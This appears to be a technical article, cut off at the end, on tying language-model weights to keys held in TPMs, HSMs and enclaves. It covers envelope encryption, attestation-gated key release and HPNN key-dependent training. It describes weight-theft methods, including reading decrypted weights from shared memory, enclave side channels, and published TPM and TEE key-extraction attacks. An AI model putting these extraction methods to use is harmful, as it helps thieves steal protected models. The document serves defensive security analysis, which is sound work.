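# Binding a model's weights to a key held in a TPM or HSM: training the key in, or adding it afterwards

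## What it means to tie a model's weights to a security chip

Once training ends, a neural network is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file and has a large enough computer can run the network, and the copy works as well as the original. In hardware binding, the company that runs the model keeps a secret key inside a security chip and tries to arrange the weights, or the computation that uses them, so that a copied file is of little use without that chip. This arrangement is called a lock. The company can make the key part of the network's computation while training is still setting the weights, which is called joint training, or apply the key to a finished model without retraining it, which is called post-hoc injection.

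A network passes its input through a sequence of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a list b, and puts each result through a simple nonlinear function σ:

h = σ(Wx + b)

The entries of W and b are the weights, which stay fixed after training. The values in h are the activations, which change with each input to the model and become the input of the next layer. A language model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, and a standard design reads nearly all of the weights for every word fragment it produces. The weights therefore have to be present in usable form wherever the multiplication happens, which causes most of the difficulty in tying them to a chip.

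### Who holds the key

The developer trains the model. The deployer, which may be the same company, runs the model on machines it owns or rents. The user sends inputs to the model and receives its outputs. The thief wants a working copy of the model.

Most research on locks began with concern about intellectual property, so the developer holds the key and the people running the model are not trusted. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026), a proposal for protecting models on small devices, is typical in that the developer generates the key and the device's own operating system is treated as hostile.

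A deployer has two reasons to want its own key. It wants to prevent stolen copies from running elsewhere, and to allow only approved weights to run on its machines. A lock that achieves the first may not achieve the second. A server that does not unlock a stolen file will still run a different, unlocked model unless the loading software checks what it loads.

Moving the key to the deployer also puts the machine's operator on the defender's side, so the possible attackers are now intruders, rogue employees and anyone else with access to the hardware. The deployer can replace the key after a leak (re-keying) without asking anyone. It can also unlock the model at any time, so the lock gives the developer or a regulator no assurance about what the deployer does.

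### Security chips and their limits

A hardware root of trust is a component that software cannot alter or read out, and the rest of the system relies on its keys and measurements. The most common is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), now at version 2.0. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the standard. Its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines a root of trust as a component that must behave as expected because nobody could detect its misbehaviour. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, connected by a slow bus. Others are firmware that runs on the main processor in a special mode, with memory that ordinary software cannot reach. In both designs, the host can reach the TPM only through a defined set of commands.

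The latest version on the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page is version 185, from March 2026. It supports two algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, according to the group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026). This is somewhat relevant to anyone protecting a file that a thief may keep for years.

A TPM uses several kinds of key. The endorsement key identifies the chip. The TPM derives it from a random seed that is in practice unique, and the manufacturer can issue a certificate for the key's public half. An attestation key signs reports about the TPM's own contents. To prevent forged reports, it can sign only digests that the TPM itself computed, and the TPM will not approve outside data for signing if the data begins with the marker used at the start of genuine reports. Storage keys encrypt other keys and small pieces of data, which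 can then be kept on an ordinary disk. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu et al., 2026) describes these keys as a tree, with a storage root key at the top that never leaves the chip and each parent key encrypting its children. The seed behind the tree changes when the TPM changes owner, which makes everything under the old seed unusable. A deployer who keeps a model key in only one TPM would therefore lose it in such a reset.

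The TPM also keeps a record of what the machine has loaded. It does so in platform configuration registers, or PCRs, of which TPM 2.0 defines 24, as Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, explain. During start-up each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes) before handing over control. It sends that hash to the TPM, which combines it with the register's old value:

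PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. Software can only extend a register's current value, not write a chosen one, so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order. The registers normally cover firmware and the operating system. They reflect a model's weights only if a program hashes the weight file and extends a register with the result.

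The TPM uses the registers for quoting and sealing. In a quote, the TPM signs a set of register values with an attestation key so that a remote party can check them against the values it expects. This is one form of attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what is in use. Sealing encrypts a small secret so that the TPM releases it only when the machine is in a specified state, usually defined by particular register values. If a thief moves the disk to another computer, or starts the original computer with altered software, the registers do not match and the secret stays encrypted.

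A sealed object holds at most 128 bytes in the format described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Trusted and Encrypted Keys*. A 256-bit key takes 32 of those bytes, while the 14-gigabyte model above is more than a hundred million times the limit. Segall writes in *Data Storage*, a set of training slides from 2012, that the TPM is strongest with data at rest and better with small, focused pieces than with bulk data. Segall also cautions that checks on machine state can lock out the machine's owner. A routine firmware update changes the registers, and the TPM will not release the key unless an administrator has already sealed a copy to the new values.

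A TPM does not stop bad software from running, either. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. The TPM lets someone else find out that the system is compromised, but other parts of the machine have to prevent the compromise.

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a sturdier and usually larger device, typically kept in a data centre. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* glossary entry defines it as a physical computing device that safeguards and manages keys and does cryptographic processing, with protection against intrusion and visible evidence of tampering. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry lists payment systems, digital identity services and public-key infrastructure as common uses. An HSM appeals to a deployer with a thousand servers because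 one HSM can serve them all, whereas a TPM belongs to one machine. But the definition doesn't require an HSM to check the state of the server requesting a key, and an HSM that checks only credentials will accept requests from an intruder who has stolen them.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can run the deployer's own program, which TPMs and HSMs ordinarily cannot. A TEE is an isolated region of a processor whose memory the host's operating system cannot read, so it can hold a key, decrypt weights and do the model's arithmetic in one protected place. Sasaki and colleagues divide TEEs into designs that isolate part of one application, such as Intel's SGX, and designs that isolate a whole virtual machine. Some recent data-centre GPUs offer a comparable mode.

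Isolating the weights in protected memory has drawbacks. Naskar points out that it leaves less memory for the rest of the machine, so reserving 2 gigabytes on an 8-gigabyte phone leaves 6. Attestation of an SGX-style enclave (the isolated region) covers only the code and initial state inside it. Sasaki and colleagues show that a malicious application can therefore call a genuine enclave, and the enclave's attestation will still pass. The enclave can also leak information. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attacker with full administrative control of the host, but no physical access, who steps an SGX enclave through its program one instruction at a time and records which memory pages it touches. The attacker can use those traces to recover the weights of simple feedforward networks whose code they already know. These networks are much simpler than a large language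 model, but the attack shows that weights inside an enclave are not automatically out of reach.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that not even the manufacturer can reproduce, so the key doesn't have to be stored. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) describes the version that uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles to 0 or 1 depending on slight mismatches between its transistors. The cell's address is the challenge, its start-up value is the response, and enough responses make a key. Temperature, voltage and ageing flip some of the bits, and a single wrong bit makes the whole key wrong, so practical designs need error correction.

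*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) applies this to weights directly. Its hardware is a grid of resistive memory cells that serves as the PUF and also stores the network's weights. A server records the device's responses to challenges, encrypts the weights with one of those responses, and sends the encrypted file along with the matching challenge. The device answers the challenge to regenerate the key, then decrypts the weights and writes them onto the same grid. The file is useless on another device. However, the server keeps its list of challenges and responses, so whoever runs it also holds the key.

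### Three properties that people call binding

People describe quite different guarantees as "binding" a model to hardware.

Tying a model's weights to a security chip can mean that nobody can read the weights file without the key. If W stands for all the weights and k for the key, the disk holds only an encrypted version, Enc_k(W). A thief who copies that file learns only its approximate size. But decryption gives back the ordinary model, which works on any machine.

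Another way to tie the weights to the chip is to make the computation go wrong without the key. The disk holds altered weights W′ that anyone can read, and the network computes f(x; W′, k), where x is the input and k is the key. With the right key, the output is as good as the original model's, or nearly so. With a random or missing key, it should be poor. The model's accuracy in that case is called the wrong-key accuracy, and the defender wants it to be low. A thief gets much more to work with than under encryption, because W′ still has structure and might be open to analysis or retraining.

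Tying a model's weights to a security chip can also mean that a third party can verify which weights ran. This requires a signed statement that ties a hash of the weights to the software that produced the output. The weights don't have to be secret, so a deployer could offer this verification even for a model whose weights are free to download. Conversely, a user who gets good answers from a locked model can infer that a working key was present, but not which model it unlocked.

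TPM terminology adds to the confusion. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) defines binding as encrypting a message with a public key whose private half is managed by a TPM. If the private half cannot leave that TPM, only that chip can decrypt the message. If it can move between chips, binding has no special significance beyond encryption, according to the same document. Binding a model to a TPM in this sense makes its file unreadable without the key, but the product may have neither of the other two properties.

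The deployer has two aims. Making stolen copies useless requires an unreadable file or a computation that depends on the key. To ensure that only approved weights run, the deployer needs software that refuses to load any others, and a way to check that nobody has replaced that software. Verification by an outsider comes closest to meeting this second aim, since an outsider can refuse to deal with a machine that reports the wrong weights.

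### Storing a key is easier than applying it

Every scheme has to get the key from the chip to the weights. A TPM can store a key for years and release it only under strict conditions, but it cannot run a large model. It is also poorly suited to decrypting one, because it has little memory and often a slow bus, so some other component must apply the key.

On an ordinary server, that component is the host's processor, working in the host's memory. Once the TPM unseals the key and software uses it, both the key and the usable weights are in memory that the operating system can read. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an unsealed key is hidden from ordinary programs but sits as plain text in system memory while the kernel uses it, and a compromised kernel or a side-channel attack could expose it. The kernel also supports protected keys, which some hardware can decrypt and use internally,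 so that the plain key never appears in memory. This doesn't solve the problem for model weights, because the valuable thing is the decrypted output, which still ends up in host memory.

The Trusted Computing Group pointed out in its 2007 overview that data decrypted outside a TPM can move to any system. So if the key is applied to the weights in ordinary host memory, the binding protects the stored file but not the running model. This is true of both encryption and key-dependent computation, because the processor needs the key, or values derived from it, to compute the right answer.

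Naskar found that stealing weights takes little effort on one class of machine, those whose CPU and accelerator share memory. The tests used an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer of this kind, and three networks: the image classifiers ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and the small language model DistilBERT-Tiny. The attack used administrator rights and a standard driver interface to translate the accelerator's addresses for the weights into physical ones, then read the weights from those locations. It recovered every byte of all three networks without exploiting a software vulnerability.

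A deployer can respond by moving decryption into a TEE or, as Naskar proposes, into an engine on the path between main memory and the accelerator. In Naskar's design, the device's private key is stored in fuses on the chip, and only a secure processor can use it. That processor recovers the model's key and passes it to the engine over an internal connection that neither the CPU nor other devices can reach. The weights stay encrypted in main memory. The engine decrypts them 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator fetches them, and the decrypted values exist briefly in the accelerator's isolated memory.

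The speed argument is sensible, because the engine can prepare its decryption stream while it waits for memory. On the Xavier, the cryptography takes 16.8 nanoseconds and the memory fetch 43.2; on an Intel laptop processor, they take 4.2 and 71.6. Naskar projects from such figures that the engine would reach 98.4% of the theoretical memory bandwidth. But nobody has built the chip. The timings come from encryption software on existing processors, used as a stand-in for the engine, and the performance model leaves out contention and other memory effects, so the projection is an upper bound. A deployer buying standard servers today also cannot simply connect a TPM to an engine like this, because a TPM hands whatever it unseals to the host.

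### What the attacker may have

Whether a lock works depends on what the thief has besides the file. Five situations cover most of the literature.

| Name | What the attacker has | How it can come about |
|---|---|---|
| File only | The stored weights, locked or encrypted, and usually the network's architecture | A stolen backup, a copied disk |
| File plus data | The file and some examples like those used in training | Public datasets, a leaked sample |
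| File plus oracle access | The file and the ability to query a correctly unlocked copy | An account with the deployer's service |
| Root on the running host | Administrator control of the operating system while the model runs | An intrusion, a rogue employee |
| Physical access | The machine itself, with its memory chips and buses | A stolen device, hostile data-centre staff |

An attacker can have some of these capabilities without the others. Someone who steals a laptop-sized device, for example, has physical access but perhaps no training data. Training data helps mainly against key-dependent locks, where the thief can try to retrain the altered weights until they work without the key. It doesn't help against an encrypted file.

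The oracle is an idea from chip security. In a practice called logic locking, designers add key inputs to a circuit so that it works properly only with the right key. In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023), the standard adversary is an untrusted factory that also has an oracle, meaning a working chip it can query. An attacker has to obtain an unlocked chip to do this, whereas any user of a public model service can already query a working model. A deployer who plans for a thief with only the model file should probably assume the thief has an oracle as well, unless the model is for internal use.

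An attacker with root on the running host can defeat any lock whose key is used in ordinary memory, for the reasons above. *EIM-TRNG* (2025) considers a weaker attacker, who lacks full root but works through a compromised driver or kernel module, or from another tenant's account on a shared cloud machine. That attacker can work out which physical memory pages hold the weights, then try to extract the weights through side channels.

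The hardware's protections are weaker against an attacker with physical access. A separate TPM sends an unsealed key across the motherboard, where a probe can read it unless the host encrypts the exchange. Naskar considers attackers who read memory chips after a cold restart, probe the memory bus or attach malicious plug-in devices, but leaves out those who open the processor package, induce faults in the chip or tamper with it before delivery. Those omissions are normal in the field, but they matter more when the weights are valuable enough to interest a government. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists resistance to physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

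## Encrypting weights under a key held in a TPM or HSM

The most direct way to tie a model to a chip leaves the network as it is and encrypts its file. Because the chip is too slow to handle the file itself, deployers normally use two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key k encrypts the weights W, and a master key m, which stays inside the chip, encrypts the data key. The deployer stores the two results:

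C = Enc_k(W)  and  B = Enc_m(k)

C is as large as the model, and B is tiny. The procedure runs as follows.

1. On a machine the deployer trusts, packaging software generates a random 256-bit data key.
2. The software encrypts the weights, usually with AES-GCM. AES is the standard cipher, and GCM is a way of using it that also produces a tag, a short value that exposes any later change to the encrypted data. GCM can process only about 64 gigabytes in one message, so the software splits a larger model, for example by layer.
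3. The chip encrypts the data key. An HSM wraps it under the master key, while a TPM seals it to the register values of an approved machine.
4. The software erases its own copy of the data key and stores C and B together on an ordinary disk.
5. When a server starts, its loading software sends B to the chip. A TPM compares the current register values with the approved ones, and an HSM checks the server's credentials. If the check passes, the chip returns the data key.
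6. The loader decrypts the weights, verifies the tags, passes the weights to the program that runs the model, and erases the data key.

Whoever controls the master key decides where the model can run. If the deployer controls it, replacing it takes little work, because only the encrypted data key changes. A deployer with a thousand TPM-equipped servers keeps one version of the encrypted weights and a thousand versions of the encrypted data key, one for each server. A leaked data key is more serious, because the deployer has to encrypt the weights again under a new key, and a thief with the leaked key and a copy of the old encrypted weights can still decrypt them.

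The tags don't prove that the weights are approved, because anyone who obtains the data key can encrypt different weights that pass the check. A deployer who wants only approved weights to run also needs a signature on the file and a loader that rejects files without a valid signature.

### Why the TPM does not decrypt the weights

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary server processor can decrypt quickly. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports decrypting one matrix of about 300 megabytes in 0.055 seconds, or roughly 5.6 gigabytes per second. For TPMs, the documentation of wolfSSL's open-source library *wolfTPM* includes benchmarks of several chips. For an HSM, Microchip's *Performance* page lists AES-GCM at 140 megabits per second, although that is a small embedded module and not the kind found in a data centre.

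| Where AES runs | Measured speed | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Server processor | 5.6 GB/s | 25 seconds |
| Embedded HSM | 17.5 MB/s | 2.2 hours |
| Infineon SLB9672 TPM | 84 KB/s | 19 days |
| STMicro ST33KTPM2X TPM | 39 KB/s | 41 days |
| Infineon SLB9673 TPM on a slow I2C bus | 3.9 KB/s | more than a year |

Another common chip, the Infineon SLB9670, does not offer bulk AES in these benchmarks. Hashing on TPMs is slow too. The SLB9672 computes SHA-256 hashes at about 85 kilobytes per second, so the host also has to hash the weights and send the TPM only the result.

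A TPM can release a data key without noticeably delaying a server's start-up, as long as something else decrypts the weights. The SLB9672, for example, takes 77 milliseconds to perform an RSA private-key operation, the slowest step in many methods of unwrapping a key.

### A prototype on a Raspberry Pi

*On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption* (Bang and Lee, presented at the MobiSec conference in December 2025) describes a small working version that locks ResNet-18 to a Raspberry Pi 4. The Pi has no TPM chip, so Bang and Lee used a firmware TPM running in OP-TEE, an open-source trusted execution environment for Arm processors.

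The packaging software encrypts only the layers whose disclosure would help a thief most, usually the classifier head (the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into category scores) and a nearby block. It removes those layers from the model file and writes each one to a separate encrypted file. When the model is loaded, the program opens a session with the TPM, satisfies the key's policy, which can include register values, and decrypts the layers one at a time.

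The scheme, as described, encrypts the layers directly with each device's own AES-256 key instead of a separate data key, so the packager has to encrypt them again for every device. This hardly matters for a few small layers, but a deployer with many servers and a large model would be better off with envelope encryption.

With two protected layers, the first load and inference took 127 milliseconds instead of 100. Later inferences still took 100, because by then the model was running normally. Bang and Lee report that setting up the TPM session took 31.6 milliseconds, decrypting the head took 3.3, and building the usable layer and wiping the temporary buffer took 1.8. If both layers take as long as the head, these steps add about 42 milliseconds with the setup and 10 without it, but the reported increase is 27. The setup alone takes longer than that, so the 127-millisecond figure probably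 leaves out at least some of it. A first load and inference from a cold start may take closer to 140 milliseconds, which is still short.

Other devices lack the key, so they cannot decrypt or load the protected layers. This stops a thief who has only the file from running the model unchanged. But the rest of ResNet-18 is unencrypted, and a thief with suitable images could try to train a new head. Bang and Lee did not test whether this would work. The same question arises for Deep-Lock and AdaLoc, which also encrypt or withhold weights from a trained model.

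They assume an attacker who has root access and can read the program's memory. They acknowledge that the prototype doesn't stop this attacker, because someone with root on the running device can see decrypted layers in memory. They describe the exposure as brief, which seems optimistic. The program wipes its temporary buffer, but it needs the decrypted layer for every later inference, and unchanged inference speed suggests that the layer stays in memory for as long as the model is loaded. They propose white-box cryptography, which hides secrets inside deliberately obscure code, as a further defence, but note that such schemes have known weaknesses.

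### Where the prototype's decryption ran

Bang and Lee write that the TPM "releases or uses" the key, which leaves it unclear whether the TPM did the decryption. Elsewhere they call the key non-exportable and say it is used only inside the TPM. The difference matters because a released key ends up in ordinary memory.

A TPM could not plausibly decrypt the usual ResNet-18 head in 3.3 milliseconds. That version of the model sorts images into 1,000 categories, so its head has 512 × 1,000 weights plus 1,000 biases, or 2.05 megabytes at four bytes each. Decrypting it in 3.3 milliseconds requires about 620 megabytes per second. The Infineon SLB9672 would take 24 seconds. A firmware TPM avoids the slow bus, but TPMs usually accept only about a kilobyte of data per command, so the head would take some 2,000 commands, each finishing in under two microseconds.

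However, 620 megabytes per second would be surprising even for the Pi's main processor, which has no special AES instructions, so the prototype may have used a smaller head. With ten categories, the head shrinks to 20.5 kilobytes, or 21 commands of 0.16 milliseconds each, and firmware on the same processor might reach that speed.

The cipher mode is better evidence of where the decryption happened. The tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_encryptdecrypt(1)*, which documents a command for encrypting data with a TPM, lists the modes CFB, CBC and ECB. wolfSSL's benchmarks cover CBC, CTR and CFB. Neither includes GCM, the mode Bang and Lee report. Software could build GCM from a TPM's simpler modes and do the rest of the arithmetic on the host, but they don't describe doing this. Most likely the TPM released a key and ordinary software decrypted the layers.

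An attacker with root can copy the decrypted layers whether or not they can copy the key, so for a single model, protecting the key matters less than it seems to. A copied key does more harm when it also decrypts other models or later versions of the same one.

### Putting the key policy in the weight file

CryptoTensors, the format Zhu and colleagues propose, applies envelope encryption to each tensor, or array of weights. It extends Safetensors, a widely used file format in which a readable header lists every tensor's name, shape and position, and the tensor data follows. CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with its own random data key, wraps all the data keys with a master key, and stores the wrapped keys in the header. The encrypted tensors are exactly as long as the originals, so existing software can still find and load them individually.

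The header also contains an access policy and a digital signature that covers it. The policy has a local part, which the loading software evaluates, and a remote part for a key broker, a server that holds master keys and controls access to them. The loader first verifies the signature, then checks the local policy, which may concern the device's identity or an attestation report. If the master key is held remotely, the loader sends the header and its evidence to the broker, which verifies the signature again and applies the remote policy before returning the key.

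Only the remote check effectively restricts someone who controls the machine, because a person with the master key in a local file can modify the loader to skip the local check. CryptoTensors uses only software encryption, and its threat model assumes that the broker is trustworthy and the keys are safe. A TPM or HSM would have to protect the master key, either by sealing it on each server or by holding it for the broker. CryptoTensors is intended for a model owner sending files to customers, but the format also allows a deployer to run the broker for its own servers.

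Because the header is readable, a thief who copies a fully encrypted CryptoTensors file still learns the shape of every layer, which is most of the architecture. If the model is based on a public design, the thief learns little new from this.

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Encryption added about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 178 kilobytes for the largest model. It also made loading much slower. The largest model's loading time rose from 21 to 108 seconds in Transformers, a popular library for running models, and from 8 to 112 seconds in vLLM, a faster serving program. Once loaded, the models generated text at nearly the same speed as without encryption.

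The delay comes mainly from copying data between buffers and converting it for Python. In the timing of the 300-megabyte matrix, decryption took 14% of the loading time and these steps took nearly all the rest. The copying also tripled peak memory use in tests that loaded files directly with PyTorch. A more careful implementation could avoid much of this, and Zhu and colleagues plan one.

The comparison also overstates the relative slowdown from encryption. The test files were on a hard disk, which cannot deliver 65 gigabytes in 8 seconds, so the operating system had presumably kept them in memory from earlier runs. A server without the file already in memory would spend minutes reading it from that disk with or without encryption, so the extra 100 seconds would be a smaller share of the total.

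CryptoTensors decrypts each tensor once and keeps the decrypted copy in memory for reuse, so an attacker with root on the running host can read it, as on the Raspberry Pi.

### Decrypting on the way to the accelerator

Naskar proposes Tessera, an engine that would decrypt weights as they move from main memory to the accelerator. To deliver a model key, the developer encrypts the key and a hash of the approved application's signing certificate with the device's public key. The device's secure processor decrypts both and loads the key into the engine only if the running application's certificate matches the hash. A deployer could do the same for its own devices, since the operation needs only their public keys.

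The engine has to start work before the encrypted weights arrive, so it uses AES in counter mode. It encrypts a counter to produce a stream of apparently random bits, the keystream, and combines that with the data by exclusive-or (XOR), which flips a data bit wherever the keystream has a 1. Decryption is the same operation. A counter must never repeat under one key. If two blocks of weights share a keystream, then

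C₁ ⊕ C₂ = W₁ ⊕ W₂

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, and the keystream has cancelled out. Many networks contain long runs of zeros, and wherever W₁ is zero, the attacker reads W₂ directly. Naskar therefore derives each counter from the physical memory address of the data. A side effect is that encrypted weights decrypt correctly only at the address for which someone encrypted them, so a deployer would need a fixed location for the model or a re-encryption step at loading. The published formula also needs a small correction. It supplies one counter for each 64-byte line, but AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so each line needs four distinct counters.

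Decrypting 64-byte lines wastes less memory traffic than decrypting whole 4-kilobyte pages. Some layers of small vision models use only 128 bytes at a time, and fetching a full page for them multiplies memory traffic by 32. Naskar estimates from published figures for other AES circuits that the engine would occupy 0.04 square millimetres of silicon and draw 90 milliwatts.

Tessera does not yet protect the weights against alteration. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, and the design can't detect the change. An attacker who can write to memory could make the model less accurate, or perhaps cause particular mistakes, without knowing the key. Naskar calls this the most important gap to close before production and outlines a fix that uses an authentication code for each line and a tree of hashes whose root stays in the secure processor.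 The fix has no timing analysis yet, and the projected bandwidth overhead of 1.6% doesn't include it. The gap is serious for a deployer who wants to ensure that only approved weights run.

### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

Large models run on data-centre GPUs, for which deployers can already buy something closer to this protection. The processor and the GPU each provide an isolated environment, and a key broker releases the data key only after receiving signed evidence about both devices and their software.

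Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three ways to get encrypted weights to a GPU. If the GPU has its own TEE, it can obtain the key directly, and the host passes along encrypted data that it can't read. A TEE on the main processor can instead decrypt the weights, encrypt them again for the GPU and send them over a protected channel. If the GPU has no TEE, the system has to attach it to the processor's TEE as an extension, and that TEE must then isolate the GPU as well. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing natively. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service, Model Vault Encrypted, that runs models in a protected virtual machine on Intel or AMD processors and uses Intel's attestation service.

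The designs assume several parties who don't trust each other. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, for example, the platform operator runs the physical machines but gets no unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. A deployer with its own data centre is both the platform operator and the holder of the key, so it has to split these roles between its own teams. The people who maintain the servers should not be able to change the key policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights out of even its own direct reach from the start of training.

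In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest identifies the weights and lists the required hardware evidence and the approved measurements of the serving software. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key broker both sign it.

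The serving software requests a single-use challenge from the broker. It generates a temporary public key and returns attestation evidence that covers the challenge, its own measurement and that public key. The broker checks the evidence against the manifest and encrypts the model key to the temporary public key. An attacker who relays a genuine server's evidence therefore receives a message that only the genuine server can decrypt. The server must also renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop serving and wipe the key.

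Siddique ran the public example with an approved measurement, and the broker released the key. When he reran it with a changed measurement, the broker withheld the key. Both runs used artificial evidence and a placeholder key, so they tested only the decision logic. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the public test suite's 91 checks also use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it has run the real exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers.

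The standard is meant to protect a builder from its customers. A deployer who is both builder and custodian can sign a new manifest whenever it likes, so the second signature no longer restrains the deployer. The arrangement still helps against intruders and individual employees, as long as different people hold the two signing keys. Siddique points out that an approved measurement identifies the software without showing that it is safe. If the approved serving program has a function that exports weights, attestation will pass and the function will still work.

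### Weights in GPU memory

Confidential computing keeps unencrypted weights out of host memory, but an unencrypted copy remains in GPU memory. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts traffic between the processor and GPU and controls who may read the GPU's memory. The copy there stays unencrypted because the GPU reads the weights constantly, and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Someone who gets past the access control, through the firmware or by probing the hardware, could read them.

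Jain and colleagues say that confidential computing adds 10 to 20% to latency and that most models run without it, which leaves the connection between processor and GPU unencrypted. They cite earlier work, Hermes, in which an observer of that connection reconstructed neural networks exactly from the traffic alone. Their proposal scatters the weights around GPU memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. It needs no new hardware, but they describe it as a way to make attacks harder, and it doesn't protect against someone who controls the host's operating system.

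### Keys extracted from chips and enclaves

All of these schemes also assume that attackers cannot extract secrets from the chip, but researchers have done so several times. The TPM-Fail study of 2019 recovered private signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from a separate, security-certified STMicroelectronics chip. In 2023 *faulTPM*, by Jacob, Werling and colleagues, showed that an attacker with a few hours of physical access to an AMD processor could extract everything its firmware TPM protected, including sealed secrets, regardless of the register values. The AMD attack is more damaging for a sealed data key because it exposes the key itself, whereas a stolen signing key lets an attacker forge reports.

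Enclaves have a similar record. WireTap, published in October 2025, extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX server. TEE.fail, published the same month, obtained attestation keys from newer Intel machines. It could also forge evidence for Intel's protected virtual machines and undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential GPUs. Both attacks need physical access to a server. StackWarp, published in January 2026, works without physical access and let a malicious host recover a private key from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP.

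An extracted attestation key is especially harmful to attestation-gated release because the attacker needs to break only one machine. With that machine's key, the attacker can imitate an approved server, and the broker will send the data key to software the attacker chose. Help Net Security, writing about Weight Custody Manifest, points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the hardware or from someone who has extracted the key. If anyone notices the theft, revoking the machine's certificate stops later requests, but it can't recover weights the attacker has already decrypted.

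A deployer is better placed here than a model owner who ships weights to customers. It knows which machines it owns, so its broker can accept evidence only from those chips and only over its internal network. A key taken from a machine bought elsewhere is then useless, but insiders who can reach a listed server remain a threat. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank work on AI security by importance. It ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing model weights eighth. That module still has to be designed and built.

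## Training a network as a function of a secret key

Once decrypted, an encrypted model is an ordinary one. Building the lock into the network's arithmetic can avoid this, because the weights in memory stay wrong and the hardware corrects the computation as it runs. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposed such a joint-training scheme, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN).

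Other researchers were already training networks with secret keys. For example, *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020) describes image classifiers trained on images altered block by block with a key, and compares them with an existing scheme that adds "passport" layers. HPNN was new because it kept the key in hardware. In *RBNN*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2021) call HPNN the first work to use a hardware root of trust to protect neural networks, and say its key sits in secure storage such as a TPM.

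### How HPNN uses the key

Each row of a layer's weight matrix, together with its bias, makes up one neuron. The model's owner picks some neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the final output, and gives each a secret bit K. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, write the value of a protected neuron as

z = (−1)^K (Ax + b)

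where A holds the neuron's stored weights, b is its stored bias and x is its input. If K is 0, nothing changes. If K is 1, the value changes sign. The result then goes through the layer's nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

A wrong key bit flips the sign of a neuron's pre-activation z. Since z and −z are never both positive, ReLU then makes the neuron active on exactly the inputs where it should be silent, and silent where it should be active. A thief who runs the file on ordinary hardware in effect sets every bit to 0. If the owner chose the bits at random, about half of the protected neurons will be wrong, and guessing a random key does no better on average.

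Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Write δ for the rate at which the loss changes with z. In an ordinary neuron, the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each weight) is δx for the weights and δ for the bias. The key adds a sign to both:

∂L/∂A = (−1)^K δx  and  ∂L/∂b = (−1)^K δ

The error signal that passes back to the previous layer picks up the same sign. The key itself stays fixed throughout training.

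In the hardware version, the accelerator multiplies inputs by the stored weights and adds up the products. A flipping unit then negates the sum before ReLU if the neuron's key bit is 1, so the corrected weights never appear in memory. Many accelerators use two's-complement integers, where negating a number means inverting all its bits and adding one, so the unit can be small, with roughly one exclusive-or gate per bit and a way to add the key bit.

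In this scheme, the developer holds the key and publishes the locked weights on a model-sharing platform. Authorised users get a device with the key embedded in its chip, so they can use the key but not read it.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that accuracy falls by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points without the key, depending on the network and dataset. This leaves a thief with at most 27% accuracy after the smallest drop and 20% after the largest. Li and colleagues later measured much smaller drops on some larger networks with up to 196 key bits. In *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (2021), Goldstein, Patil and colleagues applied HPNN to a small network that reads handwritten digits. They found that the lock strongly distorted how often the network predicted each digit, which can reveal that a lock is present.

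### One neuron by hand

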